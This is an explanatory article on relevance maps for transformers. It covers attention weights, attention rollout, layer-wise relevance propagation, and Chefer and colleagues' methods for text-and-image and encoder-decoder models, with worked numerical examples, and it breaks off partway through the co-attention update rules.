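# Relevance Propagation for Text-and-Image and Encoder-Decoder Transformers

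## How these models work and why attention weights do not explain them

A relevance map gives each part of a model's input a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. For example, if a model receives a photograph and the question "What colour is the cat?" and answers "black", a relevance map for that answer has a score for every word of the question and every region of the photograph. The image scores form a heatmap when laid over the photograph. People use these maps to debug models and to check whether a correct answer is based on sensible evidence.

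Transformers are a family of neural networks that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They now underlie most language and vision models. A transformer computes tables of numbers called attention weights as it runs, and the easiest relevance map to make is a picture of those weights. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University proposed two replacements for it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) covers models with one kind of input. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) covers models that combine text with images and models with an encoder and a decoder. In both papers, they start from the objection that attention weights leave out much of the computation.

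### Tokens, attention and layers

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In an image, it is usually a square patch or a region that a separate object detector found. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and adds a code for the token's position.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token's vector the model computes three new ones by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much the first token draws from the second, and the value is the content it draws. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

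A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV,

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Each row of A holds the attention weights of one token, and each row of O is the weighted average of value vectors that this token receives. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is positive and each row adds up to one; two scores that lie 2.2 apart become weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The division by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance one, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave softmax with almost no slope for training to follow.

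In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Cross-attention that runs in both directions between text and image is called co-attention.

A layer runs several copies of this computation, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads, with vectors of length 64. It joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another matrix, the output projection. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, without mixing tokens. Attention and the feed-forward network each have a skip connection, which adds the input to the output, so each token keeps its old content alongside the new. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The original encoder stacked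 six of these layers.

Classification models often put an extra token, CLS, which represents no word or image patch, at the front of the sequence. Its vector gathers information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the final classifier takes only that vector as input. A map explaining a classification therefore usually consists of the scores in the CLS row.

### Five arrangements of text and image

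The simplest way to combine text and images is to put both in one sequence. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) does this with a model built on the language model BERT. An object detector proposes image regions, and their features become tokens next to the words. The combined sequence then passes through twelve layers of self-attention with twelve heads each. In such a single-stream model, a word can draw on an image region from the first layer onward. This early mixing improved accuracy on a standard visual question-answering test, where the full model scored 70.8% and a variant that joined the image to the text only in a new layer at the end scored 68.2%.

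LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019) is a two-stream model. It processes the words in a branch of nine layers and the image, represented as 36 detected objects, in a branch of five. Five further layers connect the branches. Each applies cross-attention in both directions between text and image, then self-attention within each branch. The CLS token is in the text branch and its final vector is the joint output, so the image can affect an answer only through cross-attention into the text.

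Encoder-decoder models process the input and generate the output in separate modules. In machine translation, the encoder processes the source sentence with self-attention. The decoder produces the translation one word at a time, using self-attention over the words it has already produced and cross-attention to the encoder's output. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which uses the same design to detect objects in images. Its encoder receives image features arranged as a sequence. Its decoder starts from a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, and turns each one into either a box with a class label or a "no object" prediction. Unlike a translation model, DETR produces all its outputs at once.

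CLIP is a dual encoder that processes text and images separately until the final comparison. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching pairs similar vectors. The output is the cosine similarity between one vector for the whole image and one for the whole text. Because the encoders are separate, no layer contains an attention weight between a word and an image patch.

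Most recent vision-language models generate text. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a progression from dual encoders to encoder-decoder designs and then to the decoder-only models it studies, in which a language model takes image embeddings as part of its input.

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case. A vision encoder and a small connecting network turn the picture into tokens that fit the language model's embedding space. The model then processes image and text tokens as one stream and generates only text tokens. The stream grows with the answer, and at step t it contains N image tokens, T prompt tokens and t answer tokens, in the notation of *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining such models. For example, a model with 500 image tokens and a 20-token prompt works on 523 tokens at the third step. Each word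 of the answer is a separate output and can have its own relevance map.

### What a relevance map has to get right

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a class-dependent map for "cat" differs from the map for "dog" because its scores concern the output that the user chose. A class-agnostic map depends only on the input and the model, so it is the same for both. Chefer and colleagues observed in 2020 that, in practice, many computer vision methods return nearly the same map whatever class the user chooses, even when the formula includes the class.

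A map is faithful to the extent that its high scores fall on what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people would mark, such as the outline of the object. A map can have either quality without the other. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass, and a map that outlines the cow is plausible but unfaithful. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar et al., 2026) therefore separates faithfulness from localisation, its term for agreement with boxes, masks or expert marks.

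### Large weights on empty values

Attention weights are easy to mistake for relevance scores because they are positive, add up to one, and are already computed by the model. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". The weights do carry information. Li and colleagues found heads in the upper layers of VisualBERT that link a phrase such as "man wearing white shirt" to the right region of the image.

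But O = AV has two factors, and A is only one of them. Take a token that draws on two others with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Let the value vector of the heavily weighted token be (0, 0.02) and that of the other (3, 4). The contributions to the output are

0.9 × (0, 0.02) = (0, 0.018) and 0.1 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4).

Their sum is (0.3, 0.418). The token with 90% of the attention contributes a vector of length 0.018, and the token with 10% contributes a vector of length 0.5, about 28 times as long. A heatmap of the attention weights would therefore rank the two tokens in the wrong order.

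Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that this case occurs in trained models. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and measured the length of each value vector after the output projection. The separator token that marks the end of a passage received very large weights, as earlier studies had reported, but its vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. When they multiplied weight by length, the separator's contribution was small. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports the reverse mismatch in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, where value vectors with low attention can be much longer than the others.

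A token with a large weight and an empty value still affects the output, because the weights in a row must add up to one. In the example, its weight of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for the other token. If it were removed without a replacement, softmax would give the remaining token a weight of 1 and the output would be (3, 4), ten times that token's previous contribution. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that a learned key with a value fixed at zero can take over this role from the first token of a text with comparable model performance, so a sink need not contribute any content.

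Sinks also occur among image tokens, where they distort heatmaps directly. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten current vision-language models. It counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an even share of attention. In four of the models, at the layer where sinks were strongest, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. The researchers then edited the sinks' keys so that these tokens stopped attracting attention. Accuracy shifted by at most three points, because the sinks had passed on almost nothing. Their attention went back to a sink in the text rather than spreading over the image. The heatmap, however, changed a great deal. Before the edit, the most-attended image token never lay on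 the object the question was about; afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

However, not every sink can be ignored. In Google's Gemma-4 models, the sinks among the image tokens had values of ordinary size, and editing them changed the output. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish these sinks from the ones that can be ignored.

### Rollout

Even with well-behaved values, a single layer's attention weights don't reliably show how much each word contributed, because earlier layers mix content between positions. By the last layer, the vector at the fifth word's position also contains content from other positions. If we read a large weight on that vector as the importance of the fifth word, we credit the word with that other content too.

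Rollout addresses this by following attention back through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer into one matrix A, add the identity matrix I to stand for the skip connection, halve the result so that rows still add up to one, and multiply:

Â = ½(A + I) for each layer, rollout = Â(L) ⋯ Â(2) Â(1).

Some authors, including Chefer and colleagues, leave out the halving. This doubles the product once per layer but does not change the ranking of tokens.

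Take two tokens, CLS and the word "dull" from a film review, and two layers. In the first layer let CLS have the weights (0.2, 0.8) and "dull" the weights (0.4, 0.6). In the second let them have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Adding the identity and halving gives

Â(1) = rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8),
Â(2) = rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9).

The product Â(2)Â(1) has the rows (0.52, 0.48) and (0.24, 0.76). In the CLS row, "dull" scores 0.48, which is the sum of the contributions from two routes. The word's content can enter CLS in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, or it can stay in place during the first layer and enter CLS in the second, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

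Suppose a classifier uses the final CLS vector to label reviews as positive or negative. "Dull" supports the negative label and opposes the positive one, but its rollout score is 0.48 for both because no term in the rollout formula depends on the class. Swapping the classifier's two sets of output weights would reverse every prediction but leave the rollout map unchanged.

Rollout's score can also be large when the true effect is zero. Suppose content arriving by the first route raises the positive score by 1.5 per unit of weight, and content arriving by the second lowers it by 3. The effects are 0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48 and 0.16 × (−3) = −0.48, which cancel. Rollout instead adds the two weights and gives 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.48, because all its entries are positive and it can't subtract anything. Chefer and colleagues made both objections in 2020. Rollout also leaves the problem of empty values unsolved,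 because it multiplies attention matrices and never uses V.

Abnar and Zuidema's evidence supports rollout, but it is narrow. They trained a small model, with six layers and eight heads, to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, called a leave-one-out score. The table gives the average rank correlation between these scores and each of the two kinds of attention map over 2,000 sentences.

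| Map for CLS, taken at layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Rollout is far better than raw attention at the last layer, where people usually take their heatmaps. However, raw attention from the first layer does almost as well as the complete rollout, which suggests that the task was easy to solve from a few direct links between words. On DistilBERT, a compressed BERT trained here to judge sentiment, the last-layer correlation with gradients (the sensitivity of the output to each input) was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The paper acknowledges that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

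The rows of the rollout matrix also become more alike as layers are added. In the example, the two rows of Â(1) differ by 0.4 in each entry, but the rows of the two-layer product differ by only 0.28. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured the same tendency in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. When all rows are the same, every token has the same map, and rollout can no longer distinguish what reached one token from what reached another. They treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads and do not claim that it is a faithful attribution for the whole model, since it omits values, output projections, normalisation and feed-forward networks. In models that generate text, tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so early positions receive extra weight. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting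 for this bias before applying rollout to a decoder.

Rollout is still used, however. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer, arguing that it stays closer to how the model routes information than gradient-based methods do, but acknowledging that it does not discriminate between classes. This is a fair reason to use rollout to show where information could have travelled, but explaining why the model chose one answer over another requires a method whose results depend on the answer.

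### Several maps at once

Rollout also assumes that each layer has a single square matrix, with the same tokens as its rows and columns. Models with two inputs break that assumption. When LXMERT receives a 20-token question and an image represented by 36 objects, self-attention produces a 20 × 20 matrix for the text and a 36 × 36 matrix for the image, and co-attention produces a 20 × 36 matrix and a 36 × 20 matrix.

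| Model | Attention matrices (rows draw on columns) |
|---|---|
| VisualBERT | one square matrix over text and image together |
| LXMERT | text × text, image × image, text × image, image × text |
| DETR | image × image, queries × queries, queries × image |
| CLIP with a transformer as image encoder | text × text, image × image |
| Current text-generating model | one square matrix over image, prompt and answer, with later tokens blocked |

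Two 20 × 36 matrices from successive layers cannot be multiplied, and there is no identity matrix of that shape to represent the skip connection. A 20 × 36 matrix can be multiplied by a 36 × 20 one, but the result relates text to text through the image and does not measure the relevance of the image to the text. Any correct combination has to follow the routes that information takes through the particular model. Researchers were slow to address this. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published between 2020 and early 2024 and found that most attempts at explanation had concentrated on self-attention, and that cross-attention was still hard to interpret. The 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues handles the mismatch with a separate running matrix for each pair of token types and separate update rules for co-attention.

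## Relevance propagation in a transformer with one kind of input

Rollout gives the same map for every answer because it uses only attention weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the score of one output, such as "cat", and passes it backward through the network. Each layer divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, two years before the first transformer. Transformer attribution, which Chefer and colleagues posted in December 2020, adapts LRP to self-attention and combines it with gradients.

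### Conservation and the basic rule

LRP gives every neuron, meaning every single number that a layer outputs, a relevance R. At the output, the relevance equals the score f(x). From there down to the input, the total must stay the same in every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (input).

This requirement, called conservation, lets us read the input scores as shares of the output, with negative scores as evidence against it.

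Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. As Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out, dividing the score equally among all pixels satisfies it, and so does giving the whole score to the first pixel. LRP therefore adds a rule for the split. In a linear layer, neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where w are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. Input i contributes xᵢwᵢⱼ to this sum, so it receives the same fraction of the neuron's relevance. Its own relevance is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds:

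Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

The activation function that follows a linear layer needs no rule of its own, because relevance passes through it unchanged.

Take a network with two inputs, a = 1 and b = 2, and two hidden neurons with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = 2a + b = 4, h₂ = 3a − b = 1, f = h₁ + 2h₂ = 6.

The output passes a relevance of 4 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The inputs a and b contributed equally to h₁, so each receives 2 from it. Their contributions to h₂ were 3 and −2, which add up to 1, so h₂ passes (3/1) × 2 = 6 to a and (−2/1) × 2 = −4 to b. The final scores are 8 for a and −2 for b, which add up to 6.

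We can compare these scores with the effect of removing each input. Setting b to zero raises the output from 6 to 8, which agrees with b's score of −2. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 6 to 2, a loss of only 4, although a's score is 8. The difference arises because the basic rule treats h₂ as if it could keep falling below zero, but ReLU stops it at zero.

Some relevance also goes to parts of the model that are not inputs. The bias is part of zⱼ and receives relevance, so the input scores add up to the output exactly only if all biases are zero. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest setting the biases to zero to test whether an LRP program is correct. In a transformer, positional encodings also receive relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that they received between 9% and 22% of the total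 in three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT.

A more serious weakness is that when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, it passes on shares much larger than its own relevance. In the example, h₂ had a relevance of 2 but passed on 6 and −4, because its contributions were 3 and −2. With the same relevance but contributions of 3 and −2.99, it would have passed on 600 and −598. Bach and colleagues noted that relevance has no upper limit when zⱼ is close to zero, and they proposed two remedies. One moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant, which absorbs some relevance. The other treats positive and negative contributions separately.

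### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues gave such rules a theoretical basis, which they called Deep Taylor Decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value and its slopes there. To explain f(x), choose a root point x̃, which is a similar input with a score of zero. The expansion is then

f(x) ≈ Σₚ (slope of f with respect to pixel p at x̃) × (xₚ − x̃ₚ),

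and each term is the relevance of one pixel. For a photograph of a building, a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Only the pixels of the building differ between the two, so only they receive relevance.

Finding a good root point for a whole network takes a lot of computation, and the approximation can be poor. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands each neuron's function separately, since these functions are simple enough to find the root with a formula.

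The neuron h₂ = 3a − b shows how this works. Its relevance was 2, or twice its activation, so the function to expand is 2h₂. After a ReLU layer all inputs are zero or positive, so we can look for a root by shrinking the inputs with positive weights and leaving the others alone. Here h₂ reaches zero when a has fallen from 1 to 2/3. The slope of 2h₂ with respect to a is 6 and a has moved by 1/3, so a receives 6 × 1/3 = 2, which is all the relevance there is. Input b has not moved and receives nothing. The same steps for any neuron of this kind lead to the positive-only rule,

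Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺] Rⱼ,

where ⁺ means that zero replaces any negative number.

Under this rule the example gives 4 to a and 2 to b. The scores cannot grow without bound, because every share lies between zero and one. The score for a now equals the loss from removing it, but the score for b has the wrong sign, because removing b would raise the output. Montavon and colleagues state that a map with no negative scores treats the model as "devoid of contradictory evidence". Their proof that the rule conserves relevance covers networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases. For deeper networks, they approximate how a neuron's relevance depends on the layer below.

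### Activations that go negative

Elena Voita, David Talbot and colleagues had already applied LRP to a transformer in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They wanted to know which attention heads mattered, so they stopped the propagation at the heads and did not score the input. To propagate relevance to the input, Chefer and colleagues had to deal with three parts of the transformer where the existing rules work badly: activation functions, skip connections, and the matrix products inside attention.

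Transformers often use the activation function GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that returns small negative values for negative inputs. The usual form of the positive-only rule multiplies the positive part of the input by the positive part of the weight. With ReLU, this misses no positive contributions because no input is negative. With GELU, a negative input multiplied by a negative weight makes a positive contribution, which the usual form ignores. Chefer and colleagues instead keep every pair whose product xᵢwᵢⱼ is zero or positive. The table shows the shares for a neuron with three inputs.

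| Input | Weight | Contribution | Share under the basic rule | Share under the usual positive-only rule | Share under the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| −0.15 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired rule still discards evidence against the output. It only makes sure that all the evidence in favour counts.

### Skip connections

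Skip connections and attention both combine two sets of activations, u and v, that the model has computed from the input. Neither is a set of fixed weights, so both should receive relevance. For these operations Chefer and colleagues start from a general form of the LRP rule, which multiplies each element by the slope of the output with respect to it and divides by the output:

R(uⱼ) = Σᵢ uⱼ × (∂Lᵢ/∂uⱼ) × Rᵢ / Lᵢ,

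where L is the result of the operation. For a linear layer without a bias, this is the basic rule again.

A skip connection adds its two operands, so the slope is 1, and uⱼ and vⱼ receive the fractions uⱼ/(uⱼ + vⱼ) and vⱼ/(uⱼ + vⱼ) of the relevance. These fractions add up to one, so addition conserves relevance, which is the first half of the paper's Lemma 1.

Yet the individual scores can be enormous. Chefer and colleagues give the example u = eᵃ and v = 1 − eᵃ, with an incoming relevance of 1. The sum u + v is always 1, so the scores are

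R(u) = eᵃ and R(v) = 1 − eᵃ.

For a = 10, they are about 22,026 and −22,025. Their total is still 1, but as a grows, one rises and the other falls without limit. This happens because the denominator, 1, is small compared with the two numbers that add up to it. The small constant that Bach and colleagues add to the denominator would hardly help, because adding it to 1 changes little.

### Products of two activation matrices

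Attention multiplies two matrices of activations, A and V. In the previous section's example, a token attends with weights 0.9 and 0.1 to two others, whose value vectors are (0, 0.02) and (3, 4), so the output is (0.3, 0.418). Suppose each of the output's two entries has a relevance of 0.5.

The general rule gives the weight 0.9 a relevance of (0.018/0.418) × 0.5 ≈ 0.02 and the weight 0.1 the remaining 0.98. These relevances are in the right order, unlike the attention weights themselves.

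However, the rule doubles the total relevance. The attention weights together receive 1, which is all the relevance that came in, and the entries of the value vectors together receive another 1. This happens because each term of the output is the product of one weight and one value, and the rule assigns the whole term to both. The second half of Lemma 1 states that matrix multiplication does not conserve relevance in general, and the proof in the paper's appendix shows that it exactly doubles the total. Attention contains two such products, QKᵀ and AV, so the surplus would build up from layer to layer.

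### Normalising the split

Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one formula. Let Sᵤ and Sᵥ be the sums of the scores that the general rule gives to u and v, and let S be the total that came in. They replace each score of u by

R̄(uⱼ) = R(uⱼ) × [ |Sᵤ| / (|Sᵤ| + |Sᵥ|) ] × (S / Sᵤ),

and do the same for v with the roles exchanged. The last factor rescales the scores of u so that they add up to S. The factor in square brackets then reduces them to the share that u should have. In a matrix product, Sᵤ and Sᵥ both equal S, so the formula simply halves every score. In the skip connection with a = 10, it turns 22,026 and −22,025 into about 0.5 and 0.5.

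Lemma 2 proves that the formula's totals for u and v add up to S, so conservation holds again, and that each total lies between zero and S. Both properties follow from adding up the scores. The total for u is S times the fraction in square brackets, the total for v is S times the corresponding fraction, and the two fractions add up to one.

However, the lemma limits only the total for each operand, so individual scores can still be huge. Let u = (1000, −999) and v = (−999, 1000), with an incoming relevance of 1 for each entry. Since u + v = (1, 1), the general rule gives u the scores (1000, −999) and v the scores (−999, 1000). Each operand's scores already add up to 1, so the formula leaves them unchanged. Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison for related reasons. They object that it imposes conservation inside attention by rescaling afterwards, instead of using rules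 that conserve relevance in the first place, and they cite reports of numerical instability.

Normalisation can also reverse a score's sign. In the example with a = 10, v strongly opposed u and had a score of −22,025, but after normalisation its score is 0.5, which counts as support.

Layer normalisation causes a further loss of relevance, beyond the three obstacles. It rescales the numbers in a token's vector by their mean and variance, so each output depends on all of them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022), by Ali, Schnake, Wolf and colleagues, proves that under the general rule only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance survives this step, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, almost all of the relevance disappears. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes how several later LRP methods avoid this loss by treating the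 variance as a fixed number.

### The final map

Transformer attribution does not use the relevance that arrives at the input. It takes the relevance that arrives at the attention weights of each layer and combines these scores in the same way as rollout. With layers counted from the input, as in the rollout formula above, the method computes

Ā(b) = I + mean over heads of (∇A(b) ⊙ R(b))⁺ for each layer b,
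C = Ā(L) ⋯ Ā(2) Ā(1).

The paper counts layers from the output, so its product runs in the opposite order. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

R(b) is the relevance of each attention weight in layer b. It measures how much of the chosen output reached the layers above through that weight. It also takes the values into account, as in the 0.9 and 0.1 example.

∇A(b) is the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to each attention weight. It measures how much the score would rise if the weight were slightly larger, and it is negative if the score would fall.

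The method sets negative products to zero before it averages the heads, so two heads with products of 0.4 and −0.4 average to 0.2. Averaging first would give 0. Rollout counts every head equally, but here a head that has little effect on the chosen output has products near zero and adds almost nothing to the average.

The identity matrix and the multiplication across layers have the same purpose as in rollout. The CLS row of C is the map. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16, the method drops the score of CLS itself, arranges the remaining 196 scores, one per patch, in a 14 × 14 grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

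The final map does not conserve relevance, although the normalisation was meant to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names rollout and transformer relevance propagation as the two standard attribution methods for transformers, and says that the second conserves relevance at each layer. In Transformer attribution, that applies to the scores R, which start at 1 for the chosen class and keep a total of 1. Multiplying them by gradients, removing the negative products and adding the identity all change the total. The values in the final map therefore rank the tokens, but we cannot read them as shares of the class score.

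### Why the map depends on the class

The formula uses the chosen class twice. The relevance starts from that class at the output, and the gradient is taken of that class's score. The relevance alone hardly makes the map depend on the class, though in principle it could. When Chefer and colleagues applied existing LRP variants to a vision transformer, the maps for different classes were almost the same.

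*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why the positive-only rule has this effect. Under that rule, passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. It proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

A small case shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that at each layer the first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron passes on 0.4 and 0.6. If the class "cat" starts with the relevance (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1), then

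after one layer they have (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6),
after two layers they have (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48).

The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09 and is about 0.002 after five layers. Rollout's rows become similar for the same reason.

Sixt and colleagues found the effect in trained image classifiers. In VGG-16, a convolutional network, the positive-only rule gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph with both animals. Randomizing the weights of the last layers barely changed the maps, apart from their sign, even though those layers decide the prediction. Gradients do not have this problem because they contain negative numbers that can cancel. The theorem does not carry over exactly to Transformer attribution, whose rules for skip connections and attention can produce negative scores, but it explains why adding gradients was a sensible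 choice.

C is also a product of matrices without negative entries, so its rows may become similar too. It would still depend on the class, because the class affects every factor through the gradients, whereas in plain LRP it enters only once, at the top.

The example of the film review from the previous section shows the result. Rollout gave "dull" a score of 0.48 for the positive label and for the negative one. Suppose that the weight from CLS to "dull" has a relevance of 0.2 in the first layer and 0.3 in the second, whichever label we explain. Let the gradients of the negative label's score be 1 and 2, and let those of the positive label's score be −1 and −2. If all other products are zero, then for the negative label

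Ā(1) = rows (1, 0.2) and (0, 1),
Ā(2) = rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 1),

and the CLS row of Ā(2)Ā(1) is (1, 0.8). For the positive label all the products are zero or negative, both matrices equal the identity, and "dull" scores 0.

The map gives "dull" a score of 0, the same as a word with no effect, even though "dull" counts against the positive label. The method also does not fully solve the cancellation problem that Chefer and colleagues found in rollout. In the earlier example, "dull" raised a score by 0.48 through one route and lowered it by 0.48 through another. Transformer attribution drops the second route and keeps the first, so the word gets a positive score although its total effect is zero. R can also be negative, and a negative gradient multiplied by a negative relevance gives a positive product, which the method counts as support.

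### Why the method stops at self-attention

Most of the method would work with any kind of attention. The relevance rules apply to a product of two matrices of different shapes, and every attention weight has a gradient. The head average of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺ can therefore be computed for LXMERT's 20 × 36 attention matrix.

Combining the layers is difficult because the formulas for Ā and C need the same square matrices as rollout. In LXMERT, the method can multiply the text's self-attention matrices, but the CLS row of that product has 20 scores for words and none for the image. In DETR, one product relates image regions to each other and another relates object queries to each other, but neither relates a query to the image. Only VisualBERT avoids this problem, because it has a single square matrix.

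In their 2021 paper, Chefer and colleagues used a makeshift version of the 2020 method to get results for LXMERT and DETR. For cross-attention, this version uses only the last attention map and averages its heads with the formula above. It ignores all earlier mixing, so it also assigns relevance to an image object for content that came from other objects.

The 2020 method also takes more work to apply because LRP needs its own code for every type of layer, while standard deep-learning software computes gradients automatically. A new model may therefore require new code even if it uses only self-attention.

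## Relevancy matrices for text and images

In March 2021, Chefer and colleagues posted a method that removes both obstacles. It replaces the LRP scores used in Transformer attribution with attention weights, so a new type of layer needs no new code. It also keeps a separate matrix for each pair of token types, so it can follow content from the image into the text and back.

To make a map, we run the model once and save all its attention matrices. We then choose an output, such as the answer "red", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight. Finally, we go through the attention steps in the order the model performed them, using matrix arithmetic to update the relevancy matrices at each one.

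### Four matrices

A model with text and images needs four matrices. The table gives their sizes for LXMERT with a 20-token question and 36 image regions.

| Matrix | Size | What an entry measures | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rᵗᵗ | 20 × 20 | content from a word at a text position | identity |
| Rⁱⁱ | 36 × 36 | content from a region at an image position | identity |
| Rᵗⁱ | 20 × 36 | content from a region at a text position | zeros |
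| Rⁱᵗ | 36 × 20 | content from a word at an image position | zeros |

In every matrix, each row represents a position in the current layer and each column represents a token of the original input. For example, the entry in Rᵗⁱ for CLS and a bus region is the amount of that region's content that has reached the CLS position so far. Before the first attention step, each position contains only its own token, so the two square matrices start as identity matrices and the other two start as zeros.

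### Weighting the heads

Each attention step has several heads, which the method merges into one matrix (the equation numbers here are those of the paper):

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺. (5)

Transformer attribution merges the heads in the same way, except that it uses LRP relevance in place of A. Āᵗⁱ is the merged matrix for text tokens attending to image tokens, and Āᵗᵗ, Āⁱⁱ and Āⁱᵗ follow the same pattern.

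Going back to the attention weights doesn't bring back the problem of large weights on empty values, because the gradients of the weights depend on the values. The output of attention is O = AV, so raising one weight slightly adds a little of that token's value vector to the output. The gradient for the weight is therefore the dot product of the value vector with g, the gradient of the score with respect to the output vector.

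Take the earlier example of two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and values (0, 0.02) and (3, 4), and let g be (1, 1). The gradients are 0.02 and 7, and the products are

0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

The token with the large weight and the empty value now gets the lower score.

The gradient also removes attention that cannot affect the answer. LXMERT takes its answer from the text branch, so attention in the image branch after the last cross-attention into the text has a gradient of zero.

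### The self-attention rules

When text tokens draw on each other, two matrices change:

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Āᵗᵗ Rᵗᵗ, (6)
Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + Āᵗᵗ Rᵗⁱ. (7)

As in rollout, the first term represents the skip connection. Multiplying by the old matrix traces the information each position receives from others back to the input.

Eq. 7 accounts for image content already in the text tokens. If CLS attends to the word "colour", and "colour" has already received content from the bus, then CLS also receives some of that content. Before the first co-attention step, Rᵗⁱ is zero, so Eq. 7 has no effect. Self-attention among image regions follows the same two rules with t and i exchanged.

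If a model has only self-attention, applying Eq. 6 at each layer gives the product (I + Ā(L)) ⋯ (I + Ā(1)). This is the matrix C of Transformer attribution, except that Ā is computed differently.

### The co-attention rules

Co-attention needs an extra step first. Rᵗᵗ consists of the identity matrix it started from and a remainder, R̂ᵗᵗ = Rᵗᵗ − I, which holds everything that self-attention has added. As the conference version by Chefer and colleagues explains, the remainder is usually small because its entries include gradients. The authors want a token's own content and the content it took from others to count equally, so they divide each row of the remainder by its sum:

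Ŝ(m) = Σₖ R̂(m, k), (8)
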